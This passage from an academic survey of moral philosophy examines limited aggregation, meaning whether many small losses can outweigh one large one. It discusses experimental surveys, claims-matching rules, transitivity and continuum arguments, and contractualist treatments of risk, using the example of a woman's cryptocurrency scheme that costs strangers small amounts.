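A further difficulty is that whether a lost finger is relevant depends on which options are open. Voorhoeve supposes, for the sake of argument, that a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, that a thousand paraplegias outweigh one death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias. An official who can either save the billion fingers or prevent the thousand paraplegias should save the fingers. If she learns that she could instead save one person from death, the fingers become irrelevant and she should prevent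 the paraplegias. Critics including Parfit find it perplexing that an option she will not take changes what she should do.

Voorhoeve answers with a case in which you have a spare room and may decline to house an asylum seeker because you would rather live alone. Then an old friend, whom you have promised to put up, asks to stay. You may not turn him away just to live alone, but you may turn him away to house the asylum seeker. His request rules out living alone even if you don't grant it. Kelleher gives a similar answer using three Scrabble players, each of whom always beats one of the others and loses to the third. With all three in a final, a bet on any of them is reasonable, but if one is disqualified, it is reasonable to bet only on the player who beats the other. Both replies show that unchosen options can matter. They are more convincing when an official is trying to respect a dying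 person's claim than when the woman's own prospect of a larger profit makes other people's losses irrelevant.

### Surveys and experiments

Because so much depends on intuition, it matters whether people outside philosophy share it. Voorhoeve reports a 2015 online survey by Rüger that asked 532 people both of the manager's questions. Of these, 63.9 per cent thought that enough paraplegias could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could, 31.2 per cent thought neither could, 4.1 per cent thought both could and 0.8 per cent thought only headaches could. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Voorhoeve notes that people interested in aggregation were probably more likely to answer, so the sample may not represent even philosophers.

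Kneer and Viehoff recruited 127 Americans online and kept the 77 who passed their checks. They read about Dr Smith, who can open only one operating room. One room would treat ten patients per quarter with a serious condition, and the other would treat more patients with a milder condition. For each pair of conditions, participants named the number of milder cases that would justify choosing the second room or said that no number would. The table gives the percentage who said that no number would.

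| More serious condition | Constant headaches from a benign growth | Knee damage | Small cyst on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Constant headaches | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

Overall, 58 per cent refused to trade in some pairs but not in others, 39 per cent refused in every pair and 3 per cent never refused. These proportions are close to Rüger's, although the samples were very different. Kneer and Viehoff count the 58 per cent as partial aggregators, but this is a loose description, since it covers both someone who refused in five pairs out of six and someone who refused only once. The 94 per cent who would not trade lives for cysts are strong evidence against full aggregation. The evidence that people want to add up serious losses is weaker, since about two thirds would not let any number of people with constant, often severe headaches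 outweigh ten deaths.

In three earlier studies, about a third of participants also refused to trade, and in a fourth, more than half did. Kneer and Viehoff criticise these studies for using small or unusual samples, such as economics undergraduates, and for asking which outcome was better instead of what someone should do.

Voorhoeve also cites a 1990 decision in Oregon, where officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poorer Americans, by cost-effectiveness and recommended that capping teeth come before treating fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged. Daniel Hausman, a critic of Voorhoeve's principle, observes that every public health system treats minor ailments and that few people object. Voorhoeve replies that a cold can turn into a dangerous lung infection, and that citizens may pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, so treating them need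 not take money from the dying. In Oregon the treatments did compete for money, because the patients were not the main funders. The outrage is good evidence against full aggregation, but people who never add up losses would have been just as angry.

Small claims might still have an effect when larger ones are evenly balanced. Tadros (2019) argues in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* that smaller harms can counterbalance other reasons for preventing a much larger harm, even if they can't count against preventing it. Kneer and Viehoff tested a simple case with 109 people. Sally can give an antidote to one of two women dying of snakebite, and if she saves the second, she can also cure that woman's husband of a headache. When the headache would pass in thirty minutes, 55.2 per cent thought that Sally should toss a coin between the women. When it would otherwise return about once a week permanently,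 only 21.6 per cent did, and 66.7 per cent would save the woman whose husband Sally could also help. Kneer and Viehoff think the first result is a problem for views like Tadros's, on which even the brief headache should break the tie. The problem is modest, since almost half of the participants did not choose the coin.

Their last experiment bears directly on the self-concern test. They told 138 people about a hospital near a sawmill that could expand its hand surgery to save many fingers or use the money to save one patient with a head injury each quarter. Of these participants, 65.9 per cent judged that no number of fingers was enough to justify choosing the hand surgery. All participants then said what they would be morally required to sacrifice to rescue a stranger from a burning building, on a scale from nothing, through a bruised ankle and the loss of a finger, to anything short of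 death.

If people's judgements followed the test, those who gave fingers no weight against a life would have said that they must give up a finger to save a life. But about 41 per cent of them said the most they would have to sacrifice was less than a finger, while 24 per cent said they would have to accept anything short of death. Across the whole sample, the two answers were weakly correlated, and the correlation just missed statistical significance (r = .16, p = .063).

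The answers nevertheless differed in the direction the test predicts. Among people willing to trade a life for enough fingers, 60.3 per cent said they need not give up a finger themselves, against 40.7 per cent of those who refused to trade. Kneer and Viehoff report this difference as significant (p = .03), although they later say they found none. They grant that laypeople's answers cannot refute Voorhoeve, whose claim is about what morality permits, not what people believe. The participants were all American, and none of them had to judge someone who profits from the losses she imposes. Even so, their answers show a weak form of the correlation between aggregation and self-concern that Brown calls spurious.

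## Unequal and repeated small costs: adding a billion minor losses

In real schemes, victims rarely lose the same amount. Suppose the woman's cryptocurrency scheme earns her $10,000 and costs a million computer owners ten cents each, but twenty others have old machines that overheat and break, and they lose $501 each.

Pairwise comparison permits the scheme because nobody loses more than the woman gains. The losses total about $110,000 and her gain is $10,000, so Scheffler's multiplier would have to be about 11 to permit it. Under limited aggregation, the verdict depends on the broken machines. Suppose that a claim counts against any claim up to 10,000 times its size. Then a $501 loss counts against her $10,000 gain, while a ten-cent loss counts against a $501 loss but not against her gain. The broken machines cost their owners $10,020 in total, which is $20 more than she gains, so the scheme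 is wrong if her own interests get no extra weight.

Suppose the scheme also happens to save 201 customers ten cents each, or $20.10 in total. Nobody would think this excuses her, but on a natural reading of Voorhoeve's rule it does, and the million ten-cent losses make no difference.

### How the side that gained less can win

Voorhoeve's rule measures each claim against "the strongest competing claim". In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin asks what this phrase means when people on the same side have different amounts at stake. One reading, Anchor by Competition, measures each claim against the strongest claim on the opposite side.

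In Tomlin's case, a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing a severe impairment, and the ten only just outweigh the one. A mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. Then one person facing a mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the ten. The rule works through this as follows:

1. The ten severe impairments still outweigh the death by a small margin.
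2. The newcomer on the dying person's side competes with people facing severe impairments, so the newcomer's claim counts.
3. Each of the billion competes with a dying person, so none of their claims counts.
4. The newcomer's claim is enough to close the small gap, and the rescuer must now save the dying person.

If a death weighs 100, a severe impairment 10.05 and a mild one 1.1, then one death against ten severe impairments is 100 against 100.5. Adding one mild impairment to the side with the death makes it 101.1 against 100.5. Counting the billion mild impairments on the other side as well would make it 101.1 against about 1.1 billion.

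The woman's customers have the same effect. Their savings count because they compete with the $501 losses, and this brings the total on her side to $10,020.10, against $10,020 on the other side. The million strangers' losses don't count because they compete with her $10,000, although each stranger loses exactly what each customer saves.

Defenders of limited aggregation often explain odd verdicts by appealing to respect for the person with the most at stake. That doesn't help explain the reversal here, which Tomlin calls "some kind of moral alchemy". Saving the ten instead of the dying person was not disrespectful to the dying person, so saving the same ten and a billion others cannot be either.

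A second reading, Anchor by Strength, measures every claim against the strongest claim on either side. It treats equal claims equally, but it gives the wrong result in other cases. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairments instead of ten from severe ones when it learns that there is also a dying person among the hundred. The mild impairments no longer count, because they are irrelevant to death, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the death. So on this reading the crew must turn around and leave the dying person behind.

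Applied to money, Anchor by Strength would let extra damage make a wrongful scheme permissible. Suppose that two partners gain $900 each from a scheme that costs a million people ten cents each. A ten-cent loss is large enough to count against a $900 gain, and the losses total $100,000, so the scheme is wrong. If the scheme also destroys a bystander's $1,500 computer, his loss becomes the strongest claim, and the ten-cent losses are too small beside it to count. The partners' combined gain of $1,800 then outweighs his $1,500 loss, and the scheme becomes permissible.

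Tomlin tries other rules and fears that none can avoid both kinds of result. Measuring claims on different sides by different yardsticks can treat equal claims unequally, while using one yardstick for all claims can let a strong claim exclude weaker ones on its own side. Mann nevertheless defends Anchor by Competition in *The relevance view*. According to Liao and Lim, Mann argues that consistency principles of this kind don't apply to such choices. Even if that is right, it is hard to believe that the customers' ten cents matter and the strangers' don't.

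### Matching claims one by one

Both readings decide which claims are relevant before weighing any of them. Tadros, and later Tomlin with Aart van Gils, instead proposed local relevance, on which a claim can count against one rival but not another within the same choice. In a doctoral thesis, van Gils (2019) developed a more precise version, sequential claims-matching. In outline, we start with the strongest claim, set relevant claims from the other side against it, then repeat this with whatever remains.

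In the woman's case, her $10,000 offsets all but $20 of the cost of the broken machines. The customers' savings cover the remaining $20, with ten cents left over. One stranger's loss cancels those ten cents, and nothing offsets the other 999,999 losses, so the scheme counts as wrong, which is the correct verdict.

Joe Horton, in *Always Aggregate* (2018), showed that matching can also make irrelevant claims count. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, gives a version with three levels of impairment, in which ten people at one level balance one person at the next level up. Mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones, so a rescuer should save one person from a severe impairment rather than a thousand from mild ones. Suppose eleven people facing moderate impairments join each side. Ten of those who join the thousand balance the person facing the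 severe impairment, and the eleventh balances one of those who joined that person. This leaves ten moderate impairments against a thousand mild ones, which are relevant to the moderate ones and outweigh them. The rescuer should now save the side with the thousand, although the same claims were added to both sides.

James Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, shows that adding people to both sides can reverse which side has priority, even when the side that had it gains far more. A dying person has priority over a thousand people who would each lose a finger. If a hundred people facing paraplegia join the dying person, and five people who would each lose a limb join the thousand, some matching rules switch to the thousand. Hart thinks this refutes those rules.

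Steuwer keeps the matching but gives each person with a strong claim a veto. That person may exclude any type of claim that is irrelevant to theirs if counting it would make them lose. The person with the severe impairment can therefore veto the thousand mild impairments. In Tomlin's case, a veto doesn't help the dying person, because the ten severe impairments outweigh the death anyway. In the lifeboat case, the hundred people are on the dying person's side, so their claims still count and the crew carries on.

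So small claims can help the person with the most at stake but can never defeat her. Steuwer argues that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save, and that it trivialises someone's death to explain that we were busy preventing headaches. This reasoning is much weaker when the strongest claim is a claim to profit. Suppose that the scheme earns her $10,000, breaks 21 machines worth $500 each and saves 10,000 customers ten cents each. The customers' $1,000 makes the scheme permissible. Suppose instead that it breaks 19 machines and costs 10,000 strangers ten cents each. The losses now come to $10,500, more than she gains, but she can veto the strangers' $1,000 and go ahead. Surely it isn't disrespectful to tell her that she can't have $10,000 because of what it would cost other people. Steuwer defends the view only for rescues, and this example seems a good reason not to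 extend it.

Hart argues that Steuwer's view is also open to a version of Horton's objection. Hart's *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (2022) argues that neither local relevance nor its global rival can handle tie-break cases without going wrong elsewhere. Hart's proposal, Match by Closeness, matches each claim with the relevant claims nearest to it in strength. The eleven moderate impairments on each side then cancel one another, and the person facing the severe impairment still wins. The proposal also gives the right answer about the 201 customers, because their ten-cent savings cancel ten-cent losses and the broken machines then outweigh the woman's gain. But it agrees with Steuwer's view about the cases with 21 and 19 machines.

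### A line that stays put

Liao and Lim avoid this matching by using a fixed threshold, based on what people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as friendship, work and play. Claims to these needs always add up with one another, and lesser claims never count against them. Adding people to a choice can't move a claim across the threshold, so in Tomlin's case the rescuer should save the ten both before and after the newcomers arrive, whether or not a mild impairment is above the threshold.

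With a fixed line, whether she may go ahead with the uneven scheme depends on whether any single loss is above it. Ten cents is below it, and so are a $10,000 windfall for a comfortable woman and a $501 loss for someone who can easily buy a new computer. On the version Liao and Lim prefer, claims below the line may justify helping someone but never require it, so losses of this size would give her no duty to refrain, however large their total. But if one owner needed that $501 for medicine, his loss alone would defeat her claim. Liao and Lim accept that we should save one person's limb rather than give a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries.

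This approach accounts properly for the worst-hit victims, and among a million people there may well be someone for whom a modest loss is a disaster. But it does not protect the others, who would need a separate objection to taking other people's property. Liao and Lim's account of aid does not supply one.

### Small steps from a death to a headache

A fixed line also has to separate harms that are nearly alike. If a one-inch cut falls just above the line and a 0.9-inch cut falls below it, sparing one person the longer cut takes priority over sparing any number of people the shorter one.

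Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses small steps like this against the view that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Enough severe mutilations are worse than one death, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain. If each misfortune on the way down from death to a mild headache can be outweighed by enough instances of a slightly lesser one, and if "worse than" is transitive, then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

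Under the 10,000-to-one rule, the money version takes only two steps. Twenty-one losses of $500 are worse than one loss of $10,000, and 105,001 losses of ten cents are worse than the twenty-one $500 losses. By transitivity, the ten-cent losses are worse than the $10,000 loss.

One reply is to reject one of the steps. Schönherr reports that Dale Dorsey puts the break where a harm begins to interfere with someone's life projects. Schönherr objects with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but gets headaches from the noise and has to take up the flute instead. On Dorsey's view, this is worse than a million people having a month of serious migraines that leave their plans intact, which is hard to accept. Liao and Lim answer a similar worry about cuts. They say that if a one-inch cut is above the line and a shorter one is not, the one-inch cut must do something the shorter one does not,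 such as damage a muscle the person needs to move about. They add that the line may be blurred, like the one between orange and red. That is a fair answer for cuts, but it is harder to see how a $501 loss could differ in kind from a $500 one unless the owner is on the edge of poverty.

John Broome found a gap in Dorsey's statement of the argument. An endless series of harms could keep getting worse without ever becoming as bad as a death, so it isn't enough that each harm can be outweighed by enough instances of a lesser one. Schönherr thinks this is only a formal problem, because we can write out a finite chain from a death through serious migraines seven days a week, then six, then five, down to a single barely noticeable headache lasting a minute.

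The other reply is to deny transitivity. Norcross thinks this has unacceptable consequences, and illustrates them with a driver whose three-car trolley is out of control. One button sends every car down a track where one person will die, another down a track where a million people will break their legs, and a third down a track where ten billion will get mild headaches. If the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the broken legs worse than the death, then every button has a better alternative and the driver has no right choice.

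Most defenders of limited aggregation avoid saying that "worse than" is intransitive, because their view concerns what we should choose rather than which outcome is worse. Tomlin points out that even a utilitarian can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when choosing who gets a prize, if C would be especially miserable about losing to A. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, suggests that a person's claim gives us a reason to choose one option rather than a particular alternative. We can then have a reason to prevent headaches rather than serious injuries, but no reason to prevent headaches rather than a death. In a three-way choice like the driver's, Mann finds it intuitive to prevent the injuries.

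Norcross's argument is about which outcome is worse, so it weakens the woman's case less than it might seem to. We already knew that the strangers' losses were worse in total, and she claims a permission to choose the worse outcome. Someone who uses limited aggregation only to decide where that permission ends can accept Norcross's conclusion.

### Three islands in the fog

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, shows that the same circle of preferences causes trouble when a rescuer does not know whom she will reach. A ship carries medicine. Without it, the one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million on island C will each lose a finger. In thick fog, the captain is equally likely to be in any of three positions. From each, she can reach the nearest island at once or a second island after a stressful delay, but she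 cannot reach the third.

| Nearer island | Farther island | Limited aggregation says |
|---|---|---|
| A (one death) | B (1,000 arms) | Go to B |
| B (1,000 arms) | C (1,000,000 fingers) | Go to C |
| C (1,000,000 fingers) | A (one death) | Go to A |

The captain should apparently go to the farther island, since that is right wherever she is. But each island is the nearer one from one of her possible positions and the farther one from another, so every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever policy the captain follows. Going to the farther island adds a stressful wait, so all the islanders would vote for her to go to the nearer one.

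Something has to go, and different defenders give up different things:

- If we compare each person's expected harm before we decide what is relevant, the captain should go to the nearer island. This rejects Statewise Dominance, the principle that we should take an option if it would be right however the facts turned out.
- If we decide what is relevant separately for each position of the ship, she should go to the farther one. This rejects Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that we should not choose an option that gives everyone affected worse prospects.
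- If we always add up harms, she should go to C when the choice is between C and A, so the farther island is no longer right in every position. This rejects limited aggregation.
- Liao and Lim count the loss of a finger as a serious harm, so on their view enough fingers outweigh a life and the puzzle doesn't arise. The price is the common judgment that no number of fingers should outweigh a life.

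The puzzle also requires the assumption that a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one. Kowalczyk thinks this is the least plausible assumption to deny.

### Two choices or one

Horton's *Always Aggregate* contains a second objection, which applies even to views that survive the matching objection. In Hart's version, a hospital must send its resources either to a ward with one dying person or to a ward where five people would each lose a limb. Limited aggregation favours the five. In a separate choice between a hundred people facing paraplegia and a thousand who would each lose a finger, it favours the thousand. Administrators then merge the two losing wards into one group and the two winning wards into another. If the hospital should still help the winners, the thousand fingers make the difference, even though they are irrelevant to the death. Hart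 thinks it should switch to the losers, the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia.

The groups can also be paired differently. The dying person has priority over the thousand fingers, and the hundred people facing paraplegia have priority over the five limbs, so the two groups that lost before now win. No view can follow both pairings when the wards merge. Steuwer and Hart conclude that every form of limited aggregation must deny that winning groups always win when combined. Hart compares this with a football team whose players are individually worse than their opponents but play better together. The comparison is fair only if we can say what changes when the groups are combined, and Hart's answer is that the thousand fingers now compete with a death.

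Horton finds this unacceptable, and imagines a rescuer with a pair of buttons on each side. If her arms are long enough to press one on each side at once, she seems to face one large choice. If they are slightly too short, she faces two small ones, and her duty changes. Hart replies that pressing the buttons together makes no difference. Choices should be considered together when one restricts the other, for instance when saving the five limbs would prevent her from saving the hundred people from paraplegia. If she can always choose freely on each side, she should decide each side separately, however long her arms are.

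Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) raised a similar difficulty with choices involving risk. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) argues that risk isn't essential to the difficulty, and that the real conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices over time. Wu rejects those principles partly because they conflict with the permission to favour oneself.

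Suppose Scheffler's multiplier is 4, and a woman declines a chance to gain $10,000 at a cost of $40,000 to others. A week later she accepts a chance to gain $9,000 at the same cost. Each choice is permissible. But if she had known of both offers and planned these choices in advance, Scheffler's formula would forbid the plan, because accepting only the first offer would have given her $1,000 more at no extra cost to others. Anyone who believes in a permission to favour oneself must therefore already accept that permissible steps can add up to an impermissible plan.

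### One scheme or a thousand

Still, if the schemes and their losses are the same either way, she should not be able to make them permissible by choosing whether to call them one campaign or a thousand separate acts.

Suppose she runs a thousand small schemes, each of which earns her $10 and costs a thousand new people ten cents each. Together these schemes make up the basic case. Suppose instead that each scheme earns her $10 and costs one new person $15. The table gives the verdicts, assuming a multiplier of 4 for the total-cost limit, the 10,000-to-one rule for limited aggregation, and victims who can easily afford their losses.

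| View | Ten-cent schemes, judged singly | Ten-cent schemes, judged together | $15 schemes, judged singly | $15 schemes, judged together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-cost limit | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Largest-cost limit | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Limited aggregation | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fixed threshold | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

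The largest-cost limit fails with the $15 schemes. Limited aggregation fails with the ten-cent schemes, and would also fail with the $15 ones if she merged 20,000 of them. Both fail because, when every scheme has new victims, merging them makes her gain a thousand times larger without increasing any victim's loss. If every scheme had the same victims, their losses would grow as fast as her gain and the verdicts would not change.

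The fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. Losing $15 once doesn't matter to a comfortable person, but losing it a thousand times might cost him his home. Liao and Lim seem willing to count repeated harms together, since they say one minute of paralysis may not amount to a serious claim but a series of short episodes can.

Judging the whole series does not always help people with small claims. Tomlin suggests something like this approach for health services, because a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if no single ailment is. It helps people with small claims there because each person's ailments add up. In the woman's campaign it helps only her, since her profits add up while the losses are spread over new people.

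Hart's test for when choices belong together protects the strangers better. She can drop any one of the schemes without affecting the others, so each is a separate decision, and limited aggregation forbids all the ten-cent ones even if she launches them with a single click. Scheffler's formula protects the strangers in a similar way, because it compares her choice with each better option she has. Suppose one scheme earns her $9,000 and costs others $30,000, and another earns her $1,000 and costs them $10,000. With a multiplier of 4, running both is permissible if the only alternative is doing nothing. But she could drop the smaller scheme, which would cost her $1,000 and leave people $9,000 better off overall, so she must drop it.

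Now suppose she writes the software so that it runs on all million computers or on none. Hart's test would then treat the campaign as one decision, and limited aggregation would permit it. We could reply that she made the relevant choice earlier, when she could have written software that ran in separate parts. But some schemes are indivisible, perhaps because they earn nothing until they reach a million people. Limited aggregation then permits one woman to make $10,000 by taking ten cents from each of a million strangers, but forbids another to do the same only because she could have stopped halfway. On the total-cost limit, both act wrongly if the multiplier is 4.

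## A small risk of death for each of millions

In the cases so far, each stranger was certain to lose something small, but a stranger could instead face a small chance of losing something large. Suppose the woman's software makes a million strangers' computers run hot, so that each machine has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire that kills its owner. On average, one of the million strangers dies. The woman still gains $10,000, but each stranger now bears this risk instead of losing ten cents.

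If the fires start independently, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. If a life is again worth $5 million to the person who has it, each stranger's expected loss is $5, and their combined expected loss is $5 million.

The total-cost limit works here as it did for the ten-cent losses. The act is permissible only if Scheffler's multiplier is at least 499. If the multiplier is 4, she may endanger no more than 10,000 strangers, which leaves a 1 per cent chance that someone dies. To apply the largest-cost limit, we must first decide whether the largest individual cost is a risk worth $5 or a death.

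### The risk beforehand and the death afterwards

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's complaint when the outcome is uncertain. Some measure it ex ante, by the risk the person runs before anyone acts, and others measure it ex post, by the harm that someone ends up suffering.

Ex ante, each stranger has a $5 complaint, and the woman's $10,000 gain outweighs each complaint taken singly. The number of strangers makes no difference, so she could impose the same risk on all eight billion people alive, and about 8,000 of them would die. The risk could also be far higher, since a stranger's complaint matches her gain only when his risk reaches one in 500. She could impose a one-in-a-thousand risk on each of the million strangers for her $10,000, even though about a thousand of them would be expected to die.

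On the ex post view, someone will probably die so that she can have the money, and no gain of that size can justify a death. Scanlon took this view in 1998, writing that we should not discount a burden by the probability that anyone will bear it. Taken literally, this forbids her to endanger even one stranger, because that stranger might die.

Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes an ex post rule that avoids this. The rule takes the strongest complaint anyone would have in each possible outcome and averages these complaints, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the woman's case, the strongest complaint is a death if anyone dies and nothing if no one does. The chance of at least one death is 63 per cent, so the average is about $3.2 million, and she must refrain.

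This rule lets her endanger about 2,000 strangers, the number at which their total expected loss equals her gain. With so few strangers, more than one death is extremely unlikely, so the strongest complaint in each outcome is practically the whole loss. Refusing to add up different people's complaints therefore gives the same limit as strict consequentialism, which adds up everything, and leaves the woman no permission to favour herself.

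### A leg in Florida or a death in California

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, looks for a better version of the ex ante measure, using a series of cases that begins with three of Otsuka's. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people, and the government can stop it in two ways. One would release a hazard over Florida, and a resident named Bob Johnson would lose his leg. The other would release dust over California that would kill one person with a genetic predisposition and harm no one else. Nobody knows which of the forty million Californians that person is.

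Intuitively, the government should let Bob lose his leg. Yet each Californian's one-in-forty-million risk of death seems trivial compared with the certain loss of a leg. Adding up the forty million risks would give the intuitive answer, but the same method would also mean leaving Jones in agony in the transmitter room so that millions could watch football.

Steuwer's solution is to consider each person's actual chances, whatever anyone knows about them. The dust is certain to kill one particular person, the Californian with the predisposition, so her complaint has its full weight and outweighs Bob's. If the president made a speech justifying the decision to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", the speech would be addressed to exactly one person, even though nobody could name her. Contractualism requires that an act be justifiable to each person, and for Steuwer that does not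 depend on whether anyone could find the person and explain the justification to her.

In the next case, a giant roulette wheel over California drops a ball that kills exactly one person, and its spin is truly random. Otsuka would still let Bob lose his leg. Steuwer thinks the government may spin the wheel to save it, because no one is the victim until the wheel stops, so nobody can complain of more than a one-in-forty-million risk of death. Steuwer adds that a Californian would have had to accept that risk herself to save Bob's leg, just as she must call an ambulance for an injured man despite a tiny chance that it will run her over. She therefore cannot complain that the government failed to protect her from that risk.

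Steuwer calls the person killed by the dust "doomed" and the person killed by the ball "luckless". This difference helps to explain a story about the Second World War told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. In the story, only one in four pilots at an Allied air base survived their missions. Commanders rejected a plan under which half the pilots would carry extra bombs in place of the fuel they needed to get home, and the rest would not fly at all. The plan would have doubled the survival rate, but it meant sending particular people to certain death. Steuwer thinks it would be just as objectionable if every pilot took off without knowing whose plane was short of fuel.

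Steuwer counts road deaths as random even if the laws of physics settle everything in advance, which might seem to make every victim doomed. On this view, there can be real chances at the level of people and their choices even when the particles beneath follow fixed laws. No fact that can be described in terms of drivers and cars settles in advance who will die in a crash.

Steuwer also has two arguments against the ex post measure. In one, the government can use a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone in California. One death is expected, as with the wheel. But either all Californians die or none do, so even the worst-off has a complaint discounted to one in forty million. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints for improbability must therefore allow the gas and forbid the wheel. Rüger's rule has the same result in the woman's case.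 If the fires could only start all at once, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all the strangers, the strongest complaint would be worth $5, and she could go ahead.

The other argument concerns a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a little finger but expose each of them to a random one-in-forty-million risk of death. Someone in the state would probably die, so using the chemical may be wrong by the ex post measure. Santa Barbara County has only about 450,000 residents, so the chance of a death there is just over 1 per cent. Using the chemical might therefore be permissible if each county decided for itself but wrong if the state decided for all of them, although every resident would face the same risk and receive the same benefit either way.

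On Steuwer's view, what the woman may do depends heavily on how the fires start. If one computer in a million already has a hidden defect that will make it catch fire when it runs her software, its owner is certain to die and she must refrain. If the fires are random, each stranger has only a $5 complaint. Steuwer accepts limited aggregation, so these complaints may still add up if they are large enough relative to $10,000. If they are not, she may go ahead.

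That is hard to accept, and the distinction between the doomed and the luckless does little to defend it. A fair chance matters when someone has to lose, as in the choice between Bob and a Californian. Nobody has to lose anything in the woman's case, so each stranger's high chance of survival is a poor excuse. Steuwer accepts that some number of random deaths would justify overriding the contractualist verdict, as some catastrophes justify violating a right, but would still allow the government to spin the wheel if it killed ten people instead of one.

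### Can anyone regulate ordinary risks without adding?

Almost everything people do puts somebody in slight danger. Endörfer (2025) gives the examples of driving to work in a car whose brakes might fail and using an appliance that might short-circuit and start a fire, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Contractualists have to say which of these risks are permissible, and Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that they cannot do so without adding up costs and benefits across people.

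Her argument applies to both ways of judging a rule. If people judge a rule by what actually happens to them under it, someone could reject almost any rule that allows useful activity, because it will eventually kill someone. The result is what John Broome called moral gridlock. If people instead judge a rule by their prospects beforehand, each will prefer the rule that gives them the best prospects. When the risks and benefits are evenly spread, that is also the rule with the greatest total expected benefit, so the contractualist chooses the same rule as the aggregationist.

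Many contractualists use the ex post measure when harm is certain and the ex ante measure when it is merely possible. Fried thinks this explains why Scanlon would stop the broadcast to free Jones but would let a company build new transmission towers, even though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon requires only that the builders take adequate precautions.

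Fried objects that whether harm is certain depends on how we describe an act. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and doctors give it to ten million people, we can say that each patient runs a tiny risk or that about ten people will die. Both describe the same vaccinations, and it would be strange if vaccinating were permissible under one description and wrong under the other.

She also discusses a case of Sophia Reibetanz's in which one of a hundred field workers will certainly step on a mine unless a passer-by disarms it, which would give the passer-by pneumonia. The worker's injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If we discount each worker's complaint by the one-in-a-hundred chance of being injured, it is only a tenth as strong as the passer-by's. The passer-by would then be permitted to leave the mine where it is, which hardly anyone accepts.

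Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, sets out the same dilemma, and Steuwer counts him among the defenders of the ex ante measure. A contractualist who uses that measure can reply that its results match cost-benefit analysis only when the risks are evenly spread. Suppose that a million drivers each save $10 worth of trouble by using a road where one pedestrian will probably die. The drivers gain $10 million in total, against an expected loss of $5 million. If the risk falls equally on a million pedestrians, each has a $5 complaint, and using the road is permissible on both approaches. If it all falls on a hundred people who live beside the road, each runs a 1 per cent risk and has a $50,000 complaint, so each can object although the totals are the same.

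Fried agrees that protecting people who face unusually large risks is a real and desirable alternative to adding up costs. But she thinks it seldom applies, because we usually don't know who those people are or can't act on what we know.

The woman's case is uneven in a different way, since she gets all the benefit and the strangers bear all the risk. Here the ex ante contractualist permits an act that cost-benefit analysis forbids, because the woman would lose more from a ban than any one stranger would lose from permission. Judging the rule by its general acceptance does not help much. Suppose that other people endanger the same million strangers in the same way, but do not endanger one another. A stranger's combined risks outweigh what one of these people gains only when more than 2,000 of them act, and by then about 2,000 strangers would probably have died.

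### Driving to the pharmacy

Norcross argues that most of us already let convenience outweigh lives. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be slower journeys. Few people think the country is obliged to introduce one. Anyone who does must also accept an obligation to set the limit at 40 or 30, and to abolish private cars.

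One reply is that nobody can tell which victims a lower speed limit would have saved. Norcross imagines that a series of accidents has killed nearly everyone in New York City. It would be monstrous for the governor to have the few survivors rounded up, record their names and kill them, and no better to drop a hydrogen bomb on the city without finding out who they were. This shows that knowing a victim's name makes no moral difference, but it does not count against Steuwer's view, because the survivors are particular people whom the bomb is certain to kill.

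Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives an argument with numbers:

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each of them has a moderate headache for twenty-four hours.
3. Therefore, it is better that one person die than that five million people each have such a headache.

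The first premise seems right because five million such risks mean five expected deaths. The second is appealing because hardly anyone would call it foolish for someone with a bad headache to drive to a pharmacy for a remedy, even though she might die in a crash on the way.

A contractualist who measures complaints ex post must reject the second premise, because five people will probably die to spare others a headache. They will then find it hard to explain why so many people may drive to the pharmacy. An ex ante contractualist can accept the second premise, because everyone would rather run the risk than have the headache. They can reject the first premise instead, because each of the five million has only a trivial complaint against running the risk, while the one person faces certain death. But they must then save one known person however many others will die at random.

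A driver needs a permission to favour herself if she endangers pedestrians to relieve her own headache, but not if she risks only her own life. Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018) that even the remedy can add to the danger, since common painkillers occasionally cause dizziness or sudden pain, which might make a driver lose control of the car. We still think she may take a tablet for a minor headache and then drive.

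### Lazar's attempt to keep headaches from outweighing a life

Lazar wants to keep the judgment that we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of minor headaches, without forbidding everyday risks. He lays down four conditions for a principle that does this:

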